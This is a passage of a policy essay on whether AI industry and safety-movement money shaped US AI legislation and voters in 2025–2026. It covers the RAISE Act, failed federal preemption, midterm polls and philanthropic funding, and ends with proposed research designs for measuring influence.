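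A donor may not care whether the money changes who wins the election. A safe incumbent who receives a contribution will probably take the donor's call, and a legislator who fears an $8 million attack may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar. Election results don't show either kind of influence, so looking at what happened to the laws is more useful.

### What happened to the laws

The RAISE Act is the best evidence that industry pressure can work. After companies lobbied for months, Governor Hochul removed the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores about a month before she signed the bill.

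Hochul had other reasons to change the law. Adopting California's language let her say she was sparing companies a second set of rules. Companies are also unlikely to have requested the new oversight office, which they have to pay for. Lobbying probably weakened the law but did not stop it, and nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the weakening was Hochul's own preference.

The best evidence that industry money does not decide which laws pass is that preemption failed twice in 2025 despite support from large technology companies and the president. The Senate rejected the moratorium a month before Leading the Future launched, so that vote can't show whether the threat of its super PACs influences lawmakers. House leaders failed to put preemption in the defense bill that December, after the group had advertised a fund of about $100 million.

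Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for a book published in 2009 and found little connection between which side had more money and which side won. People who wanted to keep the law as it was usually succeeded, however much money they had. That pattern fits the failure of both preemption and every bill for binding federal oversight.

Companies may have more success influencing decisions made without a vote. Calls from Sacks and other technology leaders may have helped shorten the review period in Trump's June 2026 order on testing advanced models. Industry figures also have close ties to Trump's circle. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) reported in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, include executives at Sacks's venture-capital firm.

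Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's own super PAC in 2025, but OpenAI still had to hold back GPT-5.6 in June. Anthropic, whose money had helped the other side, lost its models for a week longer than OpenAI had to wait. The difference could reflect favoritism, but Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had already released a model that officials thought unsafe.

### What voters said about AI

Companies usually get their way more easily on subjects voters ignore, as the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in 2011. Whether voters appeared to ignore AI in 2026 depended heavily on how pollsters asked. The first three results below come from Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026).

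| Poll | What voters were asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | How important AI data centers were to their vote | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, paid for by OpenAI | Which of 15 issues mattered most to their vote | 3% data centers |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove their vote | 1% AI |
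| New York Times/Siena, October | Their most important issue, in their own words | Under 0.5% AI or data centers |

The NBC figure of 56 percent is high partly because voters could call as many issues important as they liked. In the same poll, 90 percent chose government corruption and 89 percent chose the cost of living. When people had to pick one issue, hardly anyone picked AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters picked the economy, more than any other issue.

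TrueDot split its sample at random to test the effect of wording. It asked half the voters how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes. OpenAI had a reason to want a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss.

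*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported the Times/Siena result and placed the truth between the safety groups' claim that AI would move votes and the industry groups' claim that it wouldn't. That seems right. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) noted that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but these voters had many other reasons to do so.

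Few voters chose a candidate because of AI, but many want stricter rules. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. After the election, Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, and they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

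Neither question covered whether Congress or the states should write the rules. Voters overwhelmingly opposed data centers in November's local ballot measures, but that did not settle the issue either. They worried most about electricity bills, and a person can oppose a data center without having a view on safety frameworks.

### The complaint about philanthropic money

Supporters of light regulation say that the safety movement has a money problem too. Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has paid for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risk. In 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was also funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. A legislator could therefore hear the same warning from a researcher, a campaign group and an aide without knowing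 that one couple's fortune supported all three. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which critics believe would benefit from rules that burden its competitors.

The foundation's defenders reply that it publishes its grants, that a charity has no product to sell, and that someone has to pay for work on dangers that companies would rather not discuss. They add that donors are unlikely to be dictating what safety groups say, since those groups disagree publicly over preemption, audits and whether to trust Anthropic.

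The reply is a good answer to the charge of greed, but a sincere donor can also have too much influence. A foundation can shape debate without dictating anyone's opinions, by choosing which people have the money to keep expressing theirs. Safety groups also aren't always the poorer side, since they spent about twice as much as their opponents on the Bores race. But the complaint would be fairer if it also covered companies that fund think tanks and trade associations, which often disclose much less than Coefficient Giving does.

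### What would show influence

The new Congress offers a good test, because members will probably have to vote on whether a federal AI law should be a floor or a ceiling. Before the midterms, Newsweek published a scorecard of lawmakers' positions on AI. Researchers could use it to check whether members supported by Leading the Future or Public First later changed position more than unsupported members of the same party from similar districts. A larger shift among the supported members would suggest influence. If they vote in line with their earlier positions, the groups mostly gave money to people who already agreed with them.

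Close primaries would provide an even better comparison, because a candidate who narrowly wins with a group's help is probably much like one who narrowly loses with the same help. If districts where the group's candidate narrowly won get representatives who vote its way far more often than districts where its candidate narrowly lost, then winning those races gains the group votes in Congress. There were too few such races in 2026 to support a firm conclusion, so researchers would have to combine several elections.

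Investigators could compare each draft of the RAISE Act with the changes that companies, safety groups and other states' officials had requested, and with the dates of their meetings and donations. If a clause that only one company had requested appeared days after its executives met the governor's staff, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than a lower fine that half the industry wanted.

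Whether money buys access is easier to test than whether it decides which laws pass. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Members of Congress and their senior aides attended those meetings three to four times as often as they did when their offices weren't told this. A group could repeat the experiment with AI bills and check whether the offices that met donors were more likely to adopt the donors' amendments.
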